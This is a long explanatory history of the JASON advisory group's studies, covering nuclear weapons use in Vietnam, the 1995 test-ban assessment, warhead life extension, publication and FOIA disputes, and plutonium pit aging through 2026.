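In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and two colleagues (1967) asked what the US would achieve by using nuclear weapons against military targets in the war zone while avoiding civilian casualties as far as practicable. They also asked what would happen if the enemy responded with nuclear weapons. They left out moral judgments. They spent a total of three working months on the study and called it "only a beginning."

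The scientists judged that bridges, airfields and missile sites suited nuclear weapons well, but troops were poor targets because they moved in small groups under forest cover and were hard to find. In one Army exercise, a two-seat reconnaissance plane made eight flights over mock targets and spotted none of them. Nuclear blasts could block a trail by flattening the forest across it, but soldiers would cut a new path, and "a tree can only be blown down once." The scientists guessed that 50,000 men could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two.

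Radioactive fallout might seem a more lasting obstacle, so they calculated what it would take to stop people from walking through it. They assumed that fallout covered a strip of land evenly and found that a person crossing on foot would receive a dose, in rem (a unit of radiation exposure), of roughly

60,000 × Y ÷ (L × V × T^1.2)

where Y is the fission yield in megatons, L the length of the front in miles, V the walking speed in miles per hour, and T the number of days since the explosions. The depth of the strip drops out, since a deeper strip spreads the same fallout more thinly but takes longer to cross. After two weeks, someone walking at three miles per hour would receive about 800 × Y ÷ L.

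The scientists assumed that a soldier could accept a dose of 40 rem, even twice, without noticeable effects. Just reaching that dose would require one megaton for every 20 miles of front, renewed every two weeks, or 130 megatons a year for 100 miles. With a typical wind, people living 200 miles away would receive about 30 rem in every two weeks that it blew toward them. If it did so half the time, the dose would be about 400 rem in a year. A barrier strong enough to stop soldiers on foot would thus be "a lethal threat" to civilians far from the battlefield.

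Dyson and colleagues estimated that replacing Rolling Thunder's conventional bombs with nuclear ones would take about 3,000 weapons a year. They relied on a study by RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, which had equated one nuclear weapon with about 12 ordinary attack flights. They were less convinced by RAND's war games. In one, 310,000 enemy soldiers marched through mountain passes within a few days, and 208 nuclear weapons killed 140,000 of them. The scientists argued that a real army would spread the movement over months, and they judged RAND's estimates about ten times too high. They expected that over several years the enemy would retreat into the forest and the war would settle into a stalemate.

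American forces, by contrast, were excellent nuclear targets because they were concentrated in 14 large bases, with about 70 areas packed with troops, aircraft and stores. If the Soviet Union supplied the enemy with 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each, a coordinated attack could essentially destroy the Americans' ability to fight in Vietnam. Even a few weapons would cause very heavy casualties. Guerrillas might bring the weapons in by truck or small boat, and insurgents elsewhere would want nuclear weapons of their own.

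The four concluded that nuclear weapons would bring "no decisive military advantage" if only the United States used them, and that using them would be very harmful if the enemy could respond. They also concluded that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic." Kucia's article for the Arms Control Association, *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, quotes a line about military advantage not outweighing political damage as the study's conclusion. That line comes from the introduction, where the four describe what most experts and the public already believed.

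The JASON scientists had strong feelings about the answer before they started, which is a fair reason to read their calculations skeptically. They made that fairly easy by showing their assumptions and marking their guesses. For example, they based the speed of trail-cutting on "an intuitive feeling" that one foot per worker per day was too little and 100 feet too much. Leaving out the moral argument was a larger risk. It made the study more persuasive to officers, but the same method would have favored using the weapons if the targets had turned out to be better.

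Deitchman believed the study worked. When he returned to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966, after the scientists had briefed their colleagues but before they published the report, he heard no more talk of nuclear weapons. He thought it reasonable to infer that McNamara had stopped it or refused to consider it.

There is no firm evidence for this. Deitchman could not remember anyone discussing the nuclear work at McNamara's briefing, where the questions were mainly about the barrier. In 2003 Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a research group in California, asked others who had been in a position to know. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director until about the time of the study, did not recall being told of it, and Hal Lewis, JASON's chairman at the time, said the study had been no big deal. Hayes also pointed out to Deitchman that in February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs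 had asked for nuclear options for relieving Khe Sanh. Johnson canceled that planning when he found out, according to the defense website 19FortyFive. His decision fits the scientists' conclusion, but the widespread opposition to nuclear use that they had described on their first page could also explain it.

The Pentagon released the report, with deletions, in December 2002. The Los Angeles Times reported a 19-year wait, but the release letter responds to a request from July 1998. The Nautilus Institute published the report in March 2003, and a senator soon cited it in a speech against any first use of nuclear weapons, saying its conclusions were as valid "as they were in 1967" (Congressional Record, 2003).

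### The protests

The bombing and barrier studies became public much sooner, when newspapers published leaked parts of the Pentagon Papers in 1971. On April 24, 1972, professors from 20 colleges and universities around New York, along with students and other supporters, occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several Jasons taught. Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* describes the occupation as nonviolent civil disobedience against the intensifying air war.

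That summer, critics confronted Jasons who had traveled to Europe. Weinrub's *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation* reprinted a statement about JASON and the Collège de France in Paris. The statement opened with the deaths of more than a thousand people from pellet bombs in the North Vietnamese town of Nam Dinh. Nam Dinh was a poor example of JASON's influence, because JASON had advised against escalating the bombing of the North. But the scientists had asked for thousands of cluster bombs to use along the trails.

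Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, was one of JASON's leading critics. He had worked on arms control as a junior member of its 1962 summer study and was not invited back, according to the interview by Aaserud (1987), *Charles Schwartz*. Ten years later he helped write *Science Against The People* (1972), by Brown, Brown and colleagues, a booklet whose subtitle accused the Jasons of developing "the latest weapon" against liberation movements.

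The protesters considered the Jasons complicit because of what the barrier did for the war as a whole. Science for the People argued that it grew into an "automated battlefield" that let the United States keep devastating Indochina while losing fewer of its own soldiers. Fewer American deaths meant less pressure at home to end the war, so a Jason who privately opposed the war could still be prolonging it. The critics also objected to the secrecy, because respected professors were "not free to answer" when people asked what they did for the Pentagon.

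That reply was honest but could hardly satisfy anyone. Deitchman later defended taking part more fully. The Jasons had hoped to help the country find a way out of the stalemate, and the barrier was supposed to ease the pressure to bomb the North. Only people with clearances could use McNamara's own intelligence to show him that the bombing was failing. The Crimson defended McNamara on similar grounds in 1967, judging it almost certain that the bombing would have escalated faster without his advice. If so, the scientists who strengthened that advice deserve a little of the credit.

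The defense is stronger for the bombing studies than for the barrier, because the Pentagon could ignore an assessment but could not easily turn it into a weapon. The Pentagon could use a design for mines and sensors whatever the Jasons hoped the barrier would replace, and they had no power to make it stop one campaign before beginning another. The protesters went too far in suggesting that the sensors made the air war possible, since the heavy bombing came first. But it was reasonable to hold the designers responsible for a system that did much of what they had designed it to do.

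Secrecy also made it harder for the Jasons to influence policy from inside the government. When the first bombing study was finished, only the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Johnson's national security adviser received copies outside McNamara's office. A year later McNamara made much the same argument as the study to the Senate subcommittee, which deferred to the unanimous judgment of the military. He could not publicly cite the distinguished weapons scientists who had examined the evidence and agreed with him. The Jasons could not speak up on his behalf either, and a member who resigned in protest would still have had to keep the findings secret.

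## How did JASON advise on nuclear tests and warhead replacement?

On August 11, 1995, President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning every nuclear test explosion, however small. Eight days earlier, a JASON panel had finished a report that supported such a treaty on technical grounds. The report and the decision agreed on nearly every technical point, but it is harder to show that the report led to the decision. JASON returned to the subject in 2009, when Congress wanted to know whether the country could maintain its old warheads without tests or would need new designs.

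### How a two-stage weapon works

A modern American warhead explodes in two stages. The first, called the primary, is a plutonium bomb that works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. It sets off the secondary, which contains fuel for fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and normally releases most of the energy.

In the primary, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium core, called the pit, until it can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Richard Garwin* (2007), Garwin, who designed the first full-scale hydrogen bomb and later served on the 1995 panel, described about fifty generations of neutrons, each roughly 2.7 times as large as the last. That growth would turn 100 neutrons into about 5 × 10^23. In less than a millionth of a second, the energy released blows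 the plutonium apart and stops the reaction.

American designers use "boosting" to get a larger explosion from the same amount of plutonium. They fill the hollow pit with deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, just before the explosives crush it. Once fission has released perhaps a few percent of the yield, the gas becomes hot enough to fuse. The fusion adds little energy itself, but its burst of neutrons greatly speeds up the fission. Every primary in the US stockpile relies on boosting.

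This makes the primary the main worry when full tests stop. If the early fission is too weak, the gas may not burn properly, and the primary may then fail to ignite the secondary. JASON measured the danger by the performance margin, the lowest yield engineers expect from a primary minus the lowest yield the weapon needs from it. Aging parts or replacement parts made by a new process could reduce that margin. Boosting is also among the hardest parts of weapons physics to simulate in a laboratory, according to Collina in *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*.

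### The end of full-scale testing

The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992. That year Congress suspended testing for nine months and required it to end by September 30, 1996, if other countries had stopped by then. In the meantime the law allowed up to 15 tests to fix specific problems of safety or reliability.

The three weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia is responsible for the electronics and other non-nuclear parts. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, had no background in nuclear weapons and surprised her staff by declining to approve the tests until she knew more. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes the meeting that followed in the spring of 1993. Von Hippel was one of four outsiders there, along with Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who would lead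 the JASON study two years later. Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, doubted that the tests had a good technical justification. Drell wanted them anyway, because he thought a test-ban treaty would need the laboratory directors' support to pass the Senate.

O'Leary was not persuaded. As von Hippel remembers it, Sandia's director then told her, in effect, that the laboratories could agree with her if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. In July Clinton sided with O'Leary against the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The White House later guaranteed the Energy Department's weapons program at least $3.6 billion a year. Much of the money supported "stockpile stewardship," a program to maintain warheads using inspections, computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

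When JASON took up the question in 1995, the government had already given up large tests and agreed to pay for an alternative. Officials still disagreed about whether a treaty should permit small tests.

### The 1995 study

In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) asked how well the United States understood each type of weapon it planned to keep, and whether underground tests at various yields would add much to its confidence in them. They reviewed the weapons' performance margins, their signs of aging, and how the laboratories had developed and certified them. They could do this only because they had access to secret data on individual warheads.

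The 14 participants included Garwin and Freeman Dyson, who had worked on the 1967 study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They also included veterans of all three weapons laboratories, such as Seymour Sack of Livermore, John Richter of Los Alamos and Robert Peurifoy of Sandia. The veterans knew which problems tests had exposed and how designers had fixed them. Their participation also made it harder to dismiss the report as the work of professors who favored arms control.

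The panel compared four levels of testing, measured by the equivalent weight of TNT:

| Yield | What a test could show | The panel's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether a weapon stays safe if its explosive goes off accidentally at one point | No present or anticipated need |
| Up to 100 tons | Some of the fission that precedes boosting | "Partial and possibly misleading" |
| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn | Some value, but only if tests continued indefinitely |
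| Over about 10 kilotons | Full primary yield and ignition of the secondary | Possibly necessary to certify the repair of a very serious flaw |

The panel saw no persuasive case that hydronuclear tests, the smallest explosions, could detect a small loss of margin. Engineers can run such a test only by altering the weapon so drastically that the primary no longer implodes as it would in use. The tests were attractive because they would barely weaken a test ban. They could also confirm that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion, but computer calculations using the records of more than 1,000 earlier tests could help answer that question.

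The argument for 500-ton tests was better. At that yield the boost gas starts to burn, and scientists can use the result to estimate the primary's full yield with some confidence. If the laboratories rebuilt an aging primary, a 500-ton test would help show that the new one worked. Drell and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that the test had to involve the rebuilt primary itself. A few years of tests under a temporary exemption would improve scientists' understanding of boosting but would not check anything built later. The laboratories would therefore have to keep testing indefinitely, which was "tantamount to remaking" a complete ban into a treaty that only limited the size of tests.

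The panel had high confidence in the existing weapons, based partly on about 150 tests of modern types over the previous 20 years. It attributed the problems found in earlier tests mainly to incomplete design work, which it believed the laboratories had since corrected. For the future, it relied on the stewardship program and on larger margins, which the laboratories could obtain cheaply by adding boost gas or replacing it more often. It also warned the laboratories against trying to improve weapons that already worked. It concluded that the United States could join a permanent test ban, provided that the treaty let a country withdraw when its "supreme national interest" required it.

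The panel stated that these conclusions assumed the United States would develop no new nuclear designs. A government that wanted new warheads could accept all of the panel's physics and still want tests. The final conclusion came closer to policy than JASON usually goes, although it concerned only whether a treaty was compatible with keeping the weapons reliable. Drell described the result more broadly in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Sidney Drell* (2007), saying the study had "really made the case" that a test ban was consistent with national security.

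### The decision to ban all tests

Officials had been debating the same yields since the spring. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, recalled the debate six years later in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*. The laboratory directors told a secret conference in Omaha that one-kiloton tests would meet most of their needs and that smaller tests would be progressively less useful. Most attendees favored a limit of a few hundred tons. Los Alamos also wanted to keep hydronuclear tests, which had taught it important safety lessons during an earlier moratorium, but Livermore considered these tests less important. Because experts at the two laboratories disagreed, the government could hardly settle the matter by asking them, but JASON could give it a third opinion from people who had seen the data.

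General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later asked the three directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable. Hecker answered that he could not say they had to, but could not promise the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests. He had in mind Drell's insistence on giving an honest answer. He believed Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the directors had called it essential.

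By August the dispute had narrowed to one unlikely case, which Robert Bell of the National Security Council described in *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). The stewardship program would take about ten years to complete, and the Pentagon worried that in the meantime someone might find a flaw in an indispensable weapon serious enough to require re-engineering the whole design. It wanted the treaty to permit tests of up to 500 tons if that happened. Clinton's advisers thought other countries were very unlikely to agree. Clinton chose to seek a complete ban and said he would be prepared to use the treaty's withdrawal clause if such a flaw were found.

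In its report, JASON told the Pentagon that a useful test for a flaw that serious might have to exceed about 10 kilotons, nearly the size of the Hiroshima explosion and 20 times the limit the Pentagon wanted. A test that large would be allowed under the withdrawal clause but not under the Pentagon's exemption.

Even so, there is little direct evidence that the report changed anyone's mind. Bell did not mention JASON at the briefing, and neither did Hecker when he described the decision. Clinton cited assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors. Withdrawal clauses are standard in treaties, so his advisers could have thought of this one without JASON. The report probably mattered most to officials who already wanted a complete ban. It gave them a technical case against small tests, signed by weapons designers, in the week that Clinton had to decide.

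Diplomacy also weighed heavily in Clinton's decision. In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it indefinitely and agreed to complete a test ban by 1996. Many countries without nuclear weapons expected the nuclear powers to stop testing in return. The day before Clinton's announcement, France, under a newly elected president, appeared to accept a complete ban. The test-ban negotiations required consensus, so any country could have blocked an exemption for small tests.

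The Independent's *US backs end to nuclear testing* reported that Clinton had overruled the Pentagon. Bell denied this and called the recommendation unanimous. The Pentagon lost its 500-ton exemption, but the military and the laboratories received substantial concessions. Clinton promised steady support for stewardship and for keeping the laboratories strong. The laboratory directors would also have to assess the weapons every year, an idea that Hecker credited to Shalikashvili. Hecker had worried that a future director would find it hard to approach a president with bad news, and annual reports would give the director a regular occasion to do so.

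Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996. It bans nuclear explosions of any yield, "not 1 kiloton, not 1 kilogram, not 1 milligram," according to the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*. It still allows experiments in which plutonium never sustains a chain reaction.

### The Senate's refusal

The treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but in October 1999 it did not win even a majority. Fifty of the 54 Republicans voted against it. Besides raising concerns about reliability, opponents doubted that the United States could catch cheaters or that a ban would stop other countries from building weapons. JASON had said little about either of these questions.

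The JASON panel noted in passing that verifying a very low limit on tests would require cooperative on-site monitoring, but said it had not studied the matter in detail. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* used this remark to argue against a ban, citing it as evidence that nobody could verify one. Clinton had similarly acknowledged in 1995 that existing monitoring would not reliably detect very small tests.

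The laboratory directors hurt the treaty's chances as well. Hecker recalled that Paul Robinson of Sandia told the Senate the treaty was a bad idea, while the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore were more careful. Senators nevertheless got the impression that all three opposed it. In 1993 Drell had feared that the treaty would be lost without the directors' support, and his political judgment holds up well. JASON could tell a president that he didn't need tests, but senators gave more weight to the directors, who had to vouch for the weapons.

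The treaty has never entered into force. By December 2025 the US debate over resuming nuclear tests was again "white hot," according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025).

### The 2009 study of old warheads

Without tests, the United States kept its warheads longer than their designers had planned. The NNSA's life extension programs replaced worn parts with nearly identical ones. The agency also wanted a Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design with wider margins. JASON reviewed the proposal in 2007. According to Arms Control Wonk's *NNSA Cover Letter to Congress* (2007), the NNSA told Congress that JASON had endorsed its scientific approach but recommended ways to strengthen the work. Work on the design ended the next year, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates still argued in September 2009 that "in one or two cases" the country would probably need new warheads.

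By then a House subcommittee had asked for a JASON study comparing the two approaches, and the NNSA had commissioned it. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) sets out three ways to extend a warhead's life:

- refurbishment, which replaces parts with nearly identical ones;
- reuse, which installs surplus nuclear parts from other types of warhead;
- replacement, which uses parts of modern design.

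JASON found "no evidence" that accumulated changes from aging and earlier repairs had increased the risk to certification, the formal judgment that a warhead meets its requirements. It said the laboratories could continue their existing approach and extend the warheads' lives "for decades, with no anticipated loss in confidence." Earlier reviews, including one by JASON, had concluded that the plutonium pits would last 85 to 100 years or more.

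JASON was less confident about staffing and inspections. It warned that unstable programs, a sense that the mission no longer mattered and a worsening work environment threatened the expertise that every option relied on. It also said the program for inspecting stored weapons was "becoming inadequate." This somewhat weakened the main finding, because a lack of evidence of trouble is less reassuring when inspections are inadequate.

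Opponents of new warheads quickly used the study to support their case. The nuclear analysts Kristensen and Oelrich correctly called it an "unambiguous rejection" of claims that the country needed new warheads to keep the arsenal reliable. *JASON LEP Study* (Lewis 2009), published the day the summary came out, went too far in declaring, "Warhead replacement is dead. Or it should be." JASON found that some safety and security features inside the nuclear parts of missile warheads would require reuse or replacement. It did not judge whether those features were worth having, and it recommended studying the benefits of reuse and replacement.

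### The laboratories' reply

In December 2009 Michael Turner, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked the three laboratory directors for their views. He released their letters the following March.

Sandia's director, Hunter (2010), made the clearest objection in *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*. He complained that JASON had stated its findings as if they covered the whole warhead when it had really studied the nuclear explosive package. Sandia's electronics and other parts aged, and some of the technology was obsolete. Hunter did not believe the stockpile could last for decades without modern replacements for those parts. His criticism was fair because JASON's summary had explicitly defined "warhead" to include the non-nuclear components. But it didn't support the case for new nuclear designs, since the government could replace old electronics without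 changing the plutonium.

George Miller of Livermore thought the public summary, read without the secret report, understated the "challenges and risks" of keeping the weapons safe and reliable. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos agreed with JASON in general but said people had misinterpreted some of the findings. He added that nobody could assume future research would increase confidence in the stockpile, because such knowledge was "fundamentally unknowable in advance" (Lugo, 2010, *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*). That is true, but it applies at least as strongly to an untested new design. Outsiders cannot fully judge Miller's objection, because the discussion he wanted readers to see is secret.

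The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* (2010) pointed out that the laboratories also had money at stake, since broader programs would bring them more work. The association favored the test ban and had its own reasons to discount the directors' letters, but it was correct that none of the directors had called for a return to testing. The directors' interest in the outcome doesn't make their technical points wrong, but it does explain why Congress wanted another opinion from people who could read the same secret files and whose salaries did not depend on the answer.

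Members of Congress could use the public summary to challenge officials. At a Senate hearing in March 2010, the NNSA's head, Thomas D'Agostino, suggested that existing methods would be enough only if the country didn't want to improve safety, security and reliability. Senator Dianne Feinstein interrupted to say that JASON had not found this, and later entered the summary into the record. An activist who attended gave this account in Arms Control Wonk's *T-D'ag Misrepresents JASON Report* (2010), a post that openly mocks D'Agostino. D'Agostino had a point about safety, because refurbishment could not provide some safety features, but not about reliability.

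The following month the Obama administration adopted a policy close to JASON's findings. The policy gave "strong preference" to refurbishment and reuse, and allowed nuclear parts to be replaced only if the president and Congress approved. Ten former laboratory directors protested that the policy would stifle creative thinking, according to *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (Kramer, 2010). The signers included Hecker and John Foster, who had suggested JASON's summer questions when he was the Pentagon's research chief. Roy Schwitters, who had led the JASON study, told senators that the policy left enough difficult work for scientists to develop their skills. The serving directors also accepted the policy, and Miller called it "workable."

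JASON's warnings about inspections and expertise met much less resistance. All three directors had endorsed them in their letters, and the administration requested about $7 billion for the nuclear weapons budget, an increase of nearly 10 percent.

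## Who decides whether a JASON report is published?

The sponsor decides, because it owns the finished report. It is also free to act on the advice or ignore it. If the sponsor withholds a report, anyone can still request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency then needs a legal ground to refuse. Between 2006 and 2026 JASON studied the aging of plutonium three times for the NNSA, which publicized the first study and initially blacked out every finding in the third.

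### The legal means

Classification is the strictest way to withhold a report. Officials classify information when they judge that releasing it would harm national security. A study of a warhead, for example, may include its performance margin, which other nuclear powers would want to know. The Jasons therefore often write a secret report and a short unclassified summary, as they did for the 2009 study of old warheads.

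An unclassified document can still carry a distribution statement, a label specifying who may have it. Statement A allows anyone to have the document, while Statement D, as worded on JASON's 2026 plutonium summary, limits it to the NNSA and its contractors.

When someone requests a document under FOIA, the agency must release it unless one of the law's exemptions applies. Exemption 5, which censors mark as "(b)(5)," covers memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain. Agencies use it to protect internal deliberation, in which case the document must precede a policy decision and contain opinions, recommendations or discussion about it. An agency can treat an outside consultant's report as internal if it asked for the report, so the exemption can cover JASON reports even though the Jasons are useful because they are outsiders. The agency may still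 release a document that the exemption covers.

The Department of Agriculture used Exemption 5 to withhold a study unrelated to weapons. In August 2018 Steven Aftergood of FAS requested *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*, which JASON had written for the department in 2016. The USDA (2019) replied the following March that it had found the 133-page report and would withhold all of it. It wanted to protect "free and frank exchange between agency personnel" and to avoid confusing the public about its policies.

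Neither reason is convincing. The Jasons were not agency personnel, and a sentence on the cover could have explained that the report was not policy. The USDA did not name any decision it was still considering more than two years after the study. The report presumably contained data and calculations that the department could have released without the recommendations. The report was unclassified, and the refusal was under appeal when Aftergood wrote about it in April 2019.

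### Why plutonium ages

A pit slowly damages itself because plutonium is radioactive. About one in 30,000 atoms of plutonium-239, the main isotope in a pit, decays each year, according to FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. A pit therefore loses about a third of one percent of these atoms in a century, which hardly matters in itself. The bigger concern is damage to the surrounding metal. Each decaying atom emits an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus, and becomes a uranium atom that recoils the other way. Both disrupt the atoms around them, and the helium can collect in tiny bubbles.

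Scientists worried that enough of this damage would change the metal's structure. Most pits use a form of plutonium called the delta phase, which a little gallium keeps stable. The delta phase differs in volume by nearly 20 percent from another form, the alpha phase, so a pit that partly changed to the alpha phase might crack. Scientists also worried about void swelling, in which radiation opens small cavities in a metal and makes it expand, as happens in nuclear reactors. But annealing, in which displaced atoms settle back into place, repairs some of the damage.

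A pit's lifetime, as weapons scientists use the term, ends long before the metal falls apart. It ends when they can no longer be confident that the primary will ignite the secondary. The unclassified version of JASON's 2006 study, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, defines the lifetime T as the age at which the performance margin M has shrunk to the size of the total uncertainty U:

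M(T) = U(T)

If a primary starts with margin M₀ and uncertainty U₀, and aging removes an amount S of the margin each year without adding to the uncertainty, then

T = (M₀ − U₀) ÷ S

To use invented numbers, if the margin starts at 4 units of yield and shrinks by 0.02 a year while the uncertainty stays at 1, the pit would last 150 years. If scientists understood aging less well, so that their uncertainty also grew by 0.01 a year, the lifetime would fall to 100 years, even though the plutonium behaved exactly as before. Research that reduces the uncertainty can therefore lengthen a pit's official life. The calculation is least reliable for weapons whose margin starts barely larger than the uncertainty, because the answer then depends heavily on how the analysts handle errors.

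### Why the lifetime affects spending

The United States has made very few pits since 1989, when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed. Los Alamos made 31 for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026). Nearly all the pits in the stockpile date from 1978 to 1989. The oldest will reach their limit in 2038 if pits last 60 years, which means the government needs a factory soon, or in 2078 if they last 100 years.

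A pit's lifetime also affects how large the factory needs to be. Under a 2018 plan, the NNSA intends to make at least 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant on the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Frank von Hippel, quoted in FAS's *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020), explained the figure as 4,000 pits divided by 50 years and noted that the country had fewer than 2,000 deployed. Making the same 4,000 over a century would require 40 a year.

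Liang reports that the NNSA's provisional estimate for the Savannah River plant alone is $25 billion. By comparison, the agency's ten-year research program on plutonium aging will cost about $1 billion, not counting new facilities and equipment, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### The 2006 study

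Los Alamos and Livermore spent five years estimating how long each type of pit would last, and Congress required JASON to check their work. The 13 Jasons on the study included Freeman Dyson, Sidney Drell and Roy Schwitters. The laboratories briefed them between July 2004 and June 2006.

The laboratories had evidence from records of underground tests that used pits of various ages, from experiments on the metal, and from computer simulations of primaries with aged plutonium. For the experiments, they also aged plutonium artificially by adding plutonium-238, which decays much faster and so causes many years' worth of damage in a short time.

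The evidence was mostly reassuring. Hemley and colleagues found no sign of void swelling and had theoretical reasons to think it would never happen. They also found no evidence in the test records of aging that would harm the stockpile's primaries within a century. Most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years," and the laboratories had proposed or begun fixes for the others. The Jasons were less sure about the plutonium's strength. Old plutonium was stronger than new when experimenters deformed it slowly, but nobody knew what that meant for a pit, which explosives crush almost instantly.

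The hundred years was a minimum, so pits would not necessarily start to fail in their second century. The Jasons based it on the laboratories' work and took no measurements of their own. The laboratories' own estimate was at least 85 years for most pits.

The NNSA publicized both figures. The agency's head, Linton Brooks, said in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability*, a press release dated November 29, 2006, that aging would not affect reliability "for decades." The agency sent JASON's review to Congress the same day. It might have preferred to keep quiet, because it was promoting the Reliable Replacement Warhead and long-lived pits weakened the case for a new design. FAS predicted that the finding would probably change little, since it thought the warhead program's real purpose was to keep a weapons production base running.

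### The 2019 letter

Senate appropriators later directed the NNSA to have JASON assess the agency's work on plutonium aging. NNSA (2020) explained in a letter to a Senate subcommittee that the request was too broad for one summer. The agency, JASON and Senate staff agreed to begin with a short update and decide afterward whether a full study was needed.

JASON delivered the update, numbered JSR-19-2A, on November 23, 2019. It had two parts, a three-page letter for public release and a secret appendix with the formal findings and recommendation. In the letter, the Jasons reported that current assessments "do not indicate any impending issues for the stockpile." But they warned that the laboratories might be applying their computer codes to pits older than the codes were valid for. They also complained that research on aging had "not been sufficiently prioritized over the past decade."

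The Jasons then urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. They reasoned that rebuilding the facilities and expertise would take so long that, even in the best case, some pits would be 80 years old before new ones replaced them. They also suggested cheaper protections, such as adjusting the boost gas to widen the margins and keeping several types of weapon so that one flaw could not disable them all.

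Outside experts found little in the letter that they could check. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposes the pit program, told FAS that the letter "provides no data at all on anything" to support faster production. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland noticed that JASON was still asking for experiments to determine when aging would become unacceptable, which implied that nobody yet knew. Their complaint was partly about secrecy, since any better evidence JASON had was in the appendix.

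In the letter, which was meant for the public, the Jasons also criticized how the NNSA and its laboratories had run their research. This gives some reason to doubt that the Jasons were returning a favor to the NNSA, which had stepped in that spring to save JASON's contract. The agency's own Defense Programs Advisory Committee had made the same criticism in 2018.

When the NNSA sent the letter to the Senate subcommittee in April 2020, it said it agreed with JASON. It enclosed responses from Los Alamos and Livermore and the advisory committee's 2018 report, adding that these did not necessarily reflect its own views. It was fair to let the laboratories answer, but the NNSA, as sponsor, and not JASON, chose what senators would receive with the letter, and the Jasons had no similar opportunity to respond to the laboratories.

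Both parts of JASON's advice had some effect. Congress ordered a ten-year research plan on aging, which the NNSA submitted in September 2021. The plan to make 80 pits a year was already a year old when JASON called for manufacturing, but the call helped officials defend it. According to *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), a press release from Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes the program, Los Alamos director Thom Mason has cited the letter as a justification. Mason argued in 2021 that nobody could prove the old pits would fail or prove they would work, so it was best to "take it off the table" by making new ones immediately. This is a reasonable argument for making some new pits as a precaution, but it would apply to pits of almost any age, since science will never supply that kind of proof.

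### The 2026 summary

Congress still wanted a full study, and in December 2022 it told the NNSA to seek a JASON assessment of pit aging by 2030 (the provision is reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal laws). Congress then commissioned the study in the fiscal year 2024 appropriations act, and JASON carried it out in 2025.

JASON's unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is numbered JSR-25-03ESU and dated March 25, 2026. It has two pages of text and a cover marked with Distribution Statement D, which gives "Critical Technology" as the reason and refers all other requests to the NNSA. The 2019 letter carried Statement A.

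On April 10 the NNSA published a draft environmental study of pit production. The agency had to prepare the study because a judge ruled in September 2024 that it had not adequately examined the program's environmental effects, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*. The public had until July 16 to comment. JASON's findings were relevant because the agency gave plutonium aging as one of its reasons for expanding production.

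On July 6 lawyers for groups that had sued the NNSA asked it to release the summary and several other documents immediately. They wrote that members of Congress had already asked for the summary without success. SRS Watch, a plaintiff that monitors the Savannah River Site, says in *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) that the agency ignored the letter.

In response to a FOIA request, the NNSA gave the Union of Concerned Scientists a copy of the JASON summary, which the group published on July 15, the day before the comment period closed. The censors had removed all the text from both pages, leaving only the headers, the footers and the mark "(b)(5)." That mark refers to the FOIA exemption for internal deliberations, although the cover restricted the document as critical technology. In the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), Dylan Spaulding, one of its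 scientists, asked whether the agency was suppressing analysis that ran counter to its program. He said one would expect the NNSA to want the study released if it supported the program.

On August 7 the NNSA reversed itself and released the two pages uncensored. It continued to withhold the full report, Liang wrote in September.

The two pages contain no warhead names or measurements. JASON's main finding was that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance." This was less reassuring than the 2006 study in one respect. Tests before 2010 had found no deterioration that mattered to a weapon, but scientists had since begun to observe "some aging effects" in naturally and artificially aged plutonium.

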